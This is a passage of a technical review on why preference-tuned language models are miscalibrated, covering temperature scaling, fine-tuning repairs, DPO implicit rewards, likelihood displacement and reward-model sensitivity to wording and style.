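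### Does written reasoning explain the poor results in mathematics?

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated in mathematics when they answered immediately, whereas Ma and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every "base" model they examined. The disagreement arises partly because the two groups use "base" differently. In Ma and colleagues' training experiments, the "base" model is Qwen3 8B with its extended thinking switched off, and Qwen's developers had already tuned that model.

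Chain-of-thought reasoning explains another part. Once a model has written out its working, the final answer mostly follows from it. The probability of that answer then measures how well it fits the working, which may be wrong. Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) report results in *CATTO* that fit this account. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3 4B to reason before choosing a label. On SNLI, which asks how one sentence bears on the truth of another, the model was right 72% of the time with an ECE of 0.25, so it must have been close to certain of nearly every label. Supervised training uses cross-entropy, so we would expect much better calibration without the reasoning.

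Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can look well calibrated on one set of worked problems and poorly calibrated on another. Before GRPO, Qwen3 8B wrote out its working on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME problems, but it had an ECE of 0.075 on MATH-500, where it solved 85% of the problems, and 0.461 on AIME, where it solved 28%. Xie and colleagues' five models all had a lower ECE on GSM8K, where they reasoned in steps, than on trivia questions, which they answered from memory. The tuned Qwen3 4B had an ECE of 0.069 on GSM8K and 0.255 on trivia, with accuracies of 92% and 54%.

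Difficulty accounts for most of this pattern. When a model's confidence is always close to 1, its ECE is close to its error rate, so its ECE rises on harder tests. Nakkiran and colleagues' results also support this explanation, because their tuned models were overconfident only on the harder problems. Chain-of-thought can't by itself explain that overconfidence, since it made their base models underconfident.

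The studies also measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues used semantic confidence, which depends on how often sampled answers agree, while Ma and colleagues used the likelihood of a response. When a model's attempts go wrong in different ways, agreement drops, but the average likelihood per token may hardly change. Most tokens in a long solution are routine algebra and connecting phrases, which a fluent model predicts easily even after it has made a mistake.

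### Repairs that rescale

Temperature scaling needs only a small set of questions with known answers and no further training of the model, but it adds almost no information about correctness. When each question has two options, it cannot change how answers rank by confidence. With more options, it can change the ranking of answers to different questions, but only because it changes how much the weaker options contribute to the total used to normalize the probabilities.

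Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compared it with further supervised training on four models. They chose models whose calibration was notably poor after RLHF or DPO, so the starting values don't represent tuned models in general. They left out Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B because it was decently calibrated in their tests. The further training used 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The first three columns of results come from other questions in the same datasets, and the last three come from ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training.

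| Model | ECE, tuned | With temperature | With further training | ARC: tuned | ARC: with temperature | ARC: with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

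Temperature scaling removed between two-fifths and three-fifths of the calibration error on familiar datasets. On ARC-Challenge, it did as well as the further training for Llama and better for Vicuna, but it barely helped OLMo 2.

Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration on unfamiliar questions. Parikh and colleagues trained a Qwen3 4B model on MMLU and tested it on five other datasets, where temperature scaling raised expected calibration error (ECE) on four. On SNLI, ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.32. The temperature also changed the model's replies and therefore its accuracy, so these results don't show the effect of rescaling alone. A developer can't assume that one temperature will suit every dataset, although Anthropic's RLHF models needed the same one on three tests.

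Moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for P(True) requires no labelled answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it lowered ECE on MMLU by 0.10 on average, about half the gap between their tuned and base models. ECE fell by 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B but by only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B, even though Qwen's confidence dropped by 0.16.

This change improves the ranking of answers only if wrong answers lose more confidence than right ones. Confidence in some wrong answers fell sharply, but overall Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear difference in how confidence shifted for right and wrong answers. The change removes a known distortion, but the evidence that it also improves the ranking is weak.

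People can still misread a rescaled score. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes another method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust outputs that are still wrong.

### Repairs that train on right answers

Xiao and colleagues cite preference collapse as the cause of the overconfidence they set out to fix. Training on a pair of answers tends to push the model's preference for the chosen one well beyond the share of people who prefer it, much as the odds rule turns a 70% majority into near certainty. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. This is plausible, but other causes, such as rewards for a confident tone, could also explain the overconfidence they observed.

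Xiao and colleagues call their repair calibration-aware fine-tuning, but the version in the table is ordinary supervised training that minimises the cross-entropy of the correct option letter. They found that adding an explicit calibration penalty made little difference, as expected from the argument about proper losses. ECE on familiar datasets fell from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07.

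This training did more than rescale the models' probabilities, since it also raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge for all four models, from 52% to 62% for Vicuna and by two to five percentage points for the others. Together with the higher AUROC that Xie and colleagues measured after supervised fine-tuning, this suggests that training on correct answers adds information about correctness to a model's probabilities. The training also largely preserved the effects of preference tuning. The share of preference pairs in which a model assigned the preferred answer a higher likelihood changed by less than two percentage points.

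Supervised training can lower a model's accuracy if the examples don't suit it. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they trained it instead on correct solutions it had written itself, its accuracy rose to 94.6%.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a limit on what such training can achieve, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Training can remove calibration error without lowering accuracy below this threshold (the calibratable regime), but some error must remain above it (the non-calibratable regime). To move models above the threshold, the researchers trained them to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers, and added a calibration penalty. Three of the four models went from about 62% accuracy to between 83% and 85%, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.10.

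This threshold is hard to square with the usual definition of ECE. A model that is right 84% of the time could give every leading answer a probability of 0.84, which would bring ECE to zero without changing any of its answers. The remaining error is therefore a result of this particular training, and a fitted remapping of the probabilities might well remove it. The more heavily trained models' extra accuracy did not carry over to new material, since they were about as accurate on ARC-Challenge as the models in the table.

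The experiment illustrates the danger of training for calibration alone. When Xiao and colleagues used only the calibration penalty, ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options.

### Adding calibration to the preference loss

Developers could instead try to prevent the damage during preference tuning. Parikh and colleagues add a second term to DPO's loss that compares the model's confidence in each token, $c$, with an estimate, $z$, of the probability that the token is right:

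$$z(1-c) + (1-z)\,c$$

They present this as a way to make $c$ match $z$, but the term isn't a proper loss. If a model is right 70% of the time, the term equals 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 at a calibrated confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so minimizing it favors full confidence. Parikh and colleagues correctly show that the term's average is never smaller than ECE, but in this example reducing the term would raise ECE from 0 to 0.3.

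The term may still help because of how it estimates $z$. During training, the right token is known, and the estimate is above one half when the model favours that token and below one half when it favours another. For chosen answers, the term therefore acts in practice as more training on correctness, raising confidence where the model is right and lowering it where the model is wrong.

Parikh and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3 4B on five datasets. It lowered ECE by 0.02 to 0.08 compared with DPO alone, but ECE was still between 0.15 and 0.26. Most of the miscalibration was already present in the supervised model that DPO started from. DPO lowered that model's ECE by 0.02 on one dataset, raised it by 0.02 on another and hardly changed it on the other three.

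The better evidence for the method is that it improves how confidence ranks answers. Parikh and colleagues had each model generate eight answers to a question and kept the one with the highest confidence. On SNLI, this lowered the DPO model's accuracy to 68%, from 75% with a single answer. With the extra term, it raised accuracy from 79% to 83%. For that to happen, confidence must tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question, and rescaling the old scores probably wouldn't achieve this.

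### Training a separate confidence number

Much recent work on reasoning models trains the model to write a confidence number after its answer instead of relying on the answer's likelihood. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives two reasons for this: likelihood measures how probable the text is, not whether it is correct, and rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself make a model well calibrated.

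*RL-ARC* (2026) describes the usual way of doing this, which combines the reward for a right answer with a Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $c$, one simple version gives an expected reward of

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40. When $c = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

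Training a model for both accuracy and calibration can lower its accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that one such method, RLCR, reached an ECE of 0.139 in mathematics, but its accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. They attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. When a model is overconfident, a training step that makes right answers more probable also tends to raise its confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it.

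Their method rewards the solution tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. The target for the confidence number combines whether that solution was correct with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question. This gave 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. On the 2024 AIME problems, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.736 for the likelihood after GRPO, so it contained information about correctness that the likelihood lacked.

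*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that if a model almost always states the same high confidence before reinforcement learning, the training rarely samples lower values and so rarely rewards them. Adding a supervised stage first to teach a wider range of values improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

Good results for a model's stated confidence don't make its answer likelihoods more trustworthy. A system that ranks answers by their token probabilities benefits from well-trained stated confidence only if its developers change it to use that confidence instead.

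## What the implicit reward measures

A tuned model's probability for an answer mixes the reference model's probability with raters' approval. With access to both models, we can separate the two again. Rearranging the formula for the ideally tuned model gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It depends on the factor by which tuning changed the answer's probability, not on how probable the answer is now. An answer that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 gets the same implicit reward as one that rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and an answer that stays at 0.9 gets zero.

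Dividing by the reference model's probability has the advantage that an answer doesn't score higher just because its wording was already predictable before tuning. But the division also removes any information about truth that the reference model's probabilities contained from pretraining. If training went exactly as the formula describes, only the reward remains, so the score is evidence of correctness only to the extent that raters' approval is.

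### From the formula to the DPO loss

DPO trains this score directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO replaces each reward with the right-hand side of the rearranged formula. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, because both answers have the same prompt, and it cancels. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the resulting probability:

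$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the margin, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Training starts with the tuned model equal to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls only when the margin increases.

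The cancellation makes DPO practical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply and nobody can compute it. But *GIFT* (2025) points out that $Z(x)$ cancels only between two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can't learn from a single answer that someone has marked as good or bad.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Leaving out $Z(x)$ doesn't change how answers to the same question rank, because it would add the same amount to each. But it can reverse the ranking of answers to different questions. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, tuning is ideal, and each of two questions has only two possible replies. One question asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference model already gave the right answer a 90% probability. The other asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, which is Astana, but the reference model splits its probability evenly between two wrong answers, Almaty and Tashkent.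 Raters dislike Almaty, a former capital, less than Tashkent, which is in another country.

| Reply | Reward | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Sydney (wrong) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.93 |
| Almaty (wrong) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Tashkent (wrong) | −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.62 |

Within each question, the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do. But across questions, the wrong answer "Almaty" scores 0.38 and the right answer "Canberra" only 0.07. $Z$ is 0.9 × e + 0.1 = 2.55 for the first question and 0.5 + 0.5/e = 0.68 for the second. Adding log $Z$ to the implicit rewards, 0.93 for the first question and −0.38 for the second, restores the true rewards.

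"Canberra" scores so low because its probability had little room to rise. No probability can exceed 1, so an answer's implicit reward can't exceed $\beta \log(1/P_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 1$, that ceiling is 0.11 for an answer that started at 90% and 4.6 for one that started at 1%. The more probable a right answer was before tuning, the lower the highest score it can get. Ranking the two answers by their tuned probabilities, 0.96 and 0.73, would have put them in the right order.

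Knowing $Z(x)$ would not solve the problem for preference data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that even unlimited comparisons identify the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. If the rewards for "Almaty" and "Tashkent" were 5 and 4 instead of 0 and −1, raters would vote the same way and ideal tuning would produce the same model. The votes therefore don't contain the information needed to compare "Almaty" with "Canberra".

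The implicit reward can therefore be safely compared only among answers to the same prompt. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a training method that does this. For each prompt, the method takes a group of responses and puts their implicit rewards and an automatic checker's verdicts on a common scale within the group, which removes the constant. It then multiplies the implicit rewards by their correlation with the verdicts, so they have almost no influence on training if they don't track correctness on that prompt.

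### How the preferred answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the two answers' probabilities only through their ratio, so it can drop by the same amount when the chosen answer's probability rises as when both probabilities fall, provided the rejected answer's falls faster. Suppose the reference model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 0.10, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
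|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Another possible result | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

In both results, the chosen answer is five times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But the chosen answer's probability doubles in the first result and halves in the second.

Researchers call the second outcome likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and cites eleven papers that report it. Each training step is meant to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. But the same parameters produce both answers, so a change that lowers one probability can also lower the other. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference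 Alignment* (2026) reports that recent work links displacement to pairs whose two answers are similar by the model's own measures, which fits this explanation.

When both answers in a preference pair lose probability during training, other outputs gain it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes one pattern, where the probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in. The loss does not require those outputs to be good. If raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", both could become less likely while "Melbourne" becomes more likely.

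Displacement also affects the implicit reward. In the last row of the table, the chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.1 × log 0.5, or −0.07. Because probabilities add up to 1, at least one other answer must have gained probability, so its implicit reward is positive. The implicit reward therefore ranks that answer, which no rater compared, above the one that raters chose. A pair constrains the difference between its two answers' implicit rewards, and the ranking of other answers depends on how the model generalises.

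### Ranking by likelihood and by implicit reward

A tuned model's likelihoods and implicit rewards can therefore rank a pair of answers differently. Suppose tuning lowers the likelihood of "Sydney" from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises that of "Canberra" from 0.30 to 0.40. "Canberra" has the higher implicit reward because its likelihood rose while that of "Sydney" fell, but "Sydney" is still the more likely answer.

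In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how accurately models rank preference pairs by likelihood and found low accuracies, mostly below 60% on common datasets. These results don't show how well the same models' implicit rewards would rank the pairs. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, and they consider the likelihood ranking more important in practice because models generate text by sampling from their likelihoods.

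The loss puts little pressure on the model to reverse a likelihood ranking that starts out badly wrong. If the reference model gives "Sydney" 1,000 times the probability of "Canberra" and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss has already dropped from 0.69 to 0.41 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Until then, "Canberra" has the higher implicit reward even though "Sydney" is still more likely.

Chen and colleagues also compared the likelihood ranking with the win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer a model's output to another model's. The two measures rose together early in tuning, but moved in opposite directions once the tuned model was far from the reference model. A model can therefore write answers that judges like better while its likelihoods become a worse guide to which existing answers judges prefer.

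### When the model can't represent the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes the model can assign any probabilities to the possible replies. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are replies, so changing one reply's probability changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the model can express. The measure of closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

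The example has three answers with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number, $\theta$. The model gives the best answer a weight of $e^{-\theta}$, the middle answer $e^{\theta}$ and the worst answer 1, then divides each weight by the total to get a probability. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three answers are equally likely. If almost all comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst, DPO must raise $\theta$ to fit them, which lowers the best answer's probability. With $\beta = 1$, training ends near $\theta = 1$, where the best answer has a probability of 9%, the middle one 67% and the worst 24%. The average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.85.

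This happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. According to Gopalan and colleagues, two-stage RLHF can't make the average reward worse in this way because it optimises the reward over the answers the model would write. A one-parameter model is much simpler than a language model, but in language models too, an answer's implicit reward can depend heavily on comparisons that didn't involve it. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to fix this, and in their tests on language models, the modified method matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

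### Sensitivity to exact words

Answers with the same meaning can use entirely different tokens, so a score that tracks correctness should change little when someone rewords an answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Both start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers inside the network that tends to reflect meaning. The implicit model uses the log-ratio of probabilities.

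Razin and colleagues first worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer $y$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that training leaves the hidden representations fixed. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_y,\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

where $h$ is an answer's hidden representation and the angle brackets measure how closely two representations align. If $y$ resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one, its score rises, even if it shares no words with either.

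For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $y$ and one from a training answer. Each term contains a similar measure of alignment, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. If tokens $u$ and $v$ occur in places with the same next-token probabilities $P$, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[u = v] - P(u) - P(v) + \sum_{t} P(t)^2$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Take a place where "yes" and "certainly" each have a probability of 0.5. If the chosen answer contains "yes", the coefficient is +0.5 for another answer with "yes" and −0.5 for one with "certainly". Training then lowers the score of the synonym as much as it raises the score of the original word, because the two compete for the same probability. The Australian example has the same problem: raising "Canberra" as the first token takes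 probability away from "It's", which usually leads to the same city.

Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with one-token answers, an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of answers it did not see in training, however long it trains. An explicit model can do better if its hidden representations are well organised.

Razin and colleagues then tested the prediction without holding the representations fixed. They used prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and wrote four answers expressing agreement, labelled as chosen, and four expressing disagreement. On this data they trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so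 training had led the implicit models to score disagreement above agreement when the wording changed.

Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences about chat answers, and another on RewardMATH, which pairs correct solutions to math problems with incorrect ones. The table gives average accuracy at ranking pairs.

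| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same answers paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different set of mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
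| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row shows the clearest failure. The implicit models learned to separate right from wrong solutions almost perfectly in one dataset but performed close to chance in another on the same subject. The explicit models reached 98.8% after the same training, so the labels contained enough information to do well.

In the third row, by contrast, implicit models trained on chat preferences did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. The theory predicts only that explicit models lose their advantage when the subject changes, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal to future work. Their result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests, because implicit rewards are fragile when wording changes but not in every new setting.

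### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

Another explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that the model seems to have to learn to produce right answers as well as recognise them, because raising an answer's implicit reward also raises the answer's probability. Producing right answers is often harder than recognising them.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank answers correctly even if it rarely produces a right one. It can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin of $\delta$ without increasing the total probability of right answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a right answer once in a billion attempts, the tuned model could rank answers perfectly and still produce a right one only about once in 45,000 attempts.

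Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is generally believed to be hard. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on pairs of routes of which only one was a valid cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When they asked the same model to write routes, it produced no valid cycles, even for networks in its training data.

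This is the clearest example of how an implicit reward differs from a likelihood. The change in probability identified the right answer almost perfectly, even though right answers remained too improbable for the model to generate any. The task was artificial and its answers had a rigid format, so there was little variation in wording to distort the measurement.

The gap between the explicit and implicit models remained when the explicit models used the hidden representations of every token, and when the implicit models dropped the reference model, so neither difference explains it. A third type of reward model, which is prompted to judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward, behaved much like the explicit models. It resembles P(True). Because it takes the answer as input instead of scoring each of its tokens, a synonym doesn't compete with the original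 word for probability.

### Substance and style in RM-Bench

An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), had found DPO models to be the better judges. GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong answers to each prompt, so a reward model could not simply favour the stronger writer's output. Some wrong answers differed from the right ones by a single term, such as "quantum entanglement" in place of "quantum superposition". Each answer came in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists.

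Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives three kinds of pairs, each scored separately. In Normal pairs, both answers have the same style, so they differ only in substance. In Easy pairs, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in Hard pairs, the wrong answer is. A model that judged only substance would do equally well on all three, while one that always chose the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy pairs, 50% on Normal pairs and 0% on Hard pairs.

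Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with explicit reward models, which they call sequence classifiers. The two models in each pair were trained on the same preference dataset, and all the models had 13 billion parameters.

| Preference data | Easy: DPO | Easy: classifier | Normal: DPO | Normal: classifier | Hard: DPO | Hard: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 53.6% | 69.2% | 63.0% | 61.4% | 69.6% | 49.7% |
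| StackExchange | 79.5% | 86.7% | 63.0% | 60.3% | 37.2% | 23.7% |
| Nectar | 86.7% | 61.5% | 64.3% | 55.5% | 25.4% | 45.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 82.8% | 87.0% | 60.2% | 54.2% | 29.5% | 15.5% |

The DPO models did better than the classifiers on Normal pairs for all four datasets, by 2 to 9 percentage points, and had higher overall averages. But they were not reliably less sensitive to style. The Nectar DPO model dropped by 61 points from Easy to Hard pairs, far more than the Nectar classifier, while the HH-RLHF DPO model favoured plainer answers. The preference data seem to matter at least as much as the type of reward model.

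The advantage was also largely confined to chat, where the wrong answers contained factual errors. Averaged over the four datasets, DPO models scored 64% there and classifiers 54%. Both were trained on people's preferences in conversation, and both scored about 51% at telling right solutions from wrong ones in mathematics, barely better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues also scored the DPO models by likelihood alone, without the reference model. Overall accuracy fell from 57.5–62.1% to 44.6–54.4%. For these models, the change in an answer's probability relative to the reference model was better evidence of correctness than the probability itself. Length probably explains part of the difference, since a raw likelihood favours short answers and dividing by the reference model's likelihood removes much of that effect.

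These findings may be compatible with those of Razin and colleagues. The RM-Bench answers came from a different writer than the training data and often covered different subjects, so the test is more like a change of domain than a paraphrase. Sensitivity to individual words might also help when the answers differ by one wrong term. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and its best DPO score on Normal pairs is 64.3%, which would give a Bayes factor of only about 1.8 for the preferred answer in a pair.

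Later results are less favourable to implicit rewards. *RMGAP* (2026) tested how well reward models adapt to diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models of similar size ranked between 61.9% and 70.0% correctly. It picked the best of several answers 31.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% to 49.2% for the explicit models. The models had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the implicit score alone, and the benchmark tests preferences more than truth.

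Explicit reward models also have trouble with style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained one from Gemma 2 9B that scored 87.6% on Easy pairs and 42.4% on Hard ones. Reweighting the training pairs raised the Hard score to 56.6% but lowered the Easy score to 73.6%, while the Normal score hardly changed, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new weights made the model depend less on style without making it a better judge of substance.

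### Training the ratio on correctness

What the log-ratio measures depends on the training labels, which need not be preferences. Preference labels leave it ambiguous. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different rewards explain the same comparisons, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters. If raters choose longer answers that are also more often right, we may not be able to tell from the data whether they valued length or correctness. Correctness labels can separate the two, provided that the wrong answers in the data are as long and fluent as the right ones.

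Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained the ratio on such labels. They sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems from Llama 3.1 8B, checked the final answers, and trained a copy of the model to give right solutions a higher ratio. One version used DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions. Another needed no pairs, because it treated $\sigma(\hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, as the probability that a solution is right. With a label $l$ of 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, its loss is

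$$L = -\,l \log \sigma(\hat r) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)$$

Yuan and colleagues then used the scores to choose among many solutions to each problem in a standard mathematics test. All versions chose better than a well-known method that needs a label for every step and whose data took about 39 times as much computation to collect. So the ratio can be trained to pick out right solutions when the labels show which solutions are right. Ratios trained on preferences had failed to pick them out in RM-Bench's mathematics problems.

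As with the Hamiltonian cycles, the ability to score solutions did not carry over to writing them. The only version that became better at solving problems was the worst at choosing among solutions. Yuan and colleagues also found that if the model had already been preference-tuned, they could leave out the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy. This differs from the result in RM-Bench, perhaps because Yuan and colleagues' candidates were all worked solutions to one problem, with fewer differences in style and length for the reference model to correct.

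Although the second loss is cross-entropy, a proper loss, it can't turn the implicit reward into a calibrated probability that is comparable across problems, because the ratio can't rise enough on easy ones. Suppose that 90% of the reference model's solutions to an easy problem are right. Tuning can raise their total probability to 100% at most, a factor of 1.11. Averaged over the right solutions that the reference model writes, the implicit reward therefore can't exceed $\beta \log 1.11$. At the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used, that is about 0.005, and $\sigma(0.005)$ is 50.1%. A typical right solution to an easy problem therefore can't score close to 100%, even if it is almost certainly right, whereas an explicit reward model's scores aren't limited in this way. Training can still make the wrong solutions much less likely, so the implicit reward may separate right from wrong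 within the problem.

Labels for whole solutions also leave the rewards for individual steps uncertain. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that training constrains only the total of the token scores, and many different sets of scores can satisfy that constraint. Some may reward formatting that happens to accompany success. Their method instead trains the average log-ratio after every token to predict whether the solution will end in a right answer. They tested it on ProcessBench, which measures whether a model can locate the first error in a solution, using an F1 score that runs from 0 to 100 and balances two kinds of accuracy. A small Qwen3 model scored 39.1 with this method, 25.4 with the method of Yuan and colleagues, and 27.8 with DPO. The three methods were much closer when the task was only to choose among whole solutions, with accuracies of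 28.1%, 26.3% and 25.1%.

Even this target is the chance that the solution eventually succeeds, which is different from whether the current step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the solution later recovers, and a later error gives a correct step a bad label. The chance of success also depends on which model writes the remaining steps, so Gao and colleagues keep retraining the score as that model changes.

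## Likelihood as a measure of familiar wording

Familiar wording is wording that the model predicts easily, whether or not the text is true. A high likelihood may therefore mean only that an answer is phrased in an ordinary way. A plain likelihood includes the full effect of predictable wording, some of which an implicit reward cancels.

A model can give a false sentence a higher likelihood than a true one because its wording is more familiar. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but its phrasing is very common. "Of Australia the capital Canberra is" is true, but the odd word order makes most of its tokens hard to predict, and most models would probably find it less likely than the false sentence. Likelihoods can also differ greatly between two sentences that state the same fact, such as the everyday "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the more formal "The Commonwealth of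 Australia has its capital at Canberra".

We can write the likelihood of a text as a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{text} \mid x) = P(\text{meaning} \mid x) \times P(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning}, x)$$

The first factor is the total probability of all replies with that meaning, and the second is this wording's share of the total. In the Australian example, replies naming Canberra have a total probability of 0.55, and the bare word "Canberra" accounts for 64% of it, or about 0.35. Replies naming Sydney have a total of 0.45, but the bare word "Sydney" accounts for 89% of it, or about 0.40, so "Sydney" is the more likely text.

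The second factor matters more in longer answers, because there are far more ways to word them. Suppose a right answer has a total probability of 0.9 spread evenly over 10,000 wordings, and a wrong answer has 0.1 spread evenly over 100 stock phrases. Each wording of the wrong answer is then about 11 times as likely as each wording of the right one.

### Competition between wordings

Holtzman and colleagues, who named surface form competition, also proposed correcting for it by comparing an answer's probability after the question with its probability in that kind of task generally. Even an answer that was likely to begin with then scores well only if the question made it more likely.

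In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried a similar correction on models that should know the same things. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models, one on English text and the other on a Spanish translation of it. Each model then answered the easier ARC science questions in its own language.

| How the model answers | English model | Spanish model |
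|---|---|---|
| Highest log-probability | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Highest log-probability per character | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Highest log-probability per token | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| Largest gain in log-probability from the question | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| Writes its own answer | 33.1% | 33.2% |

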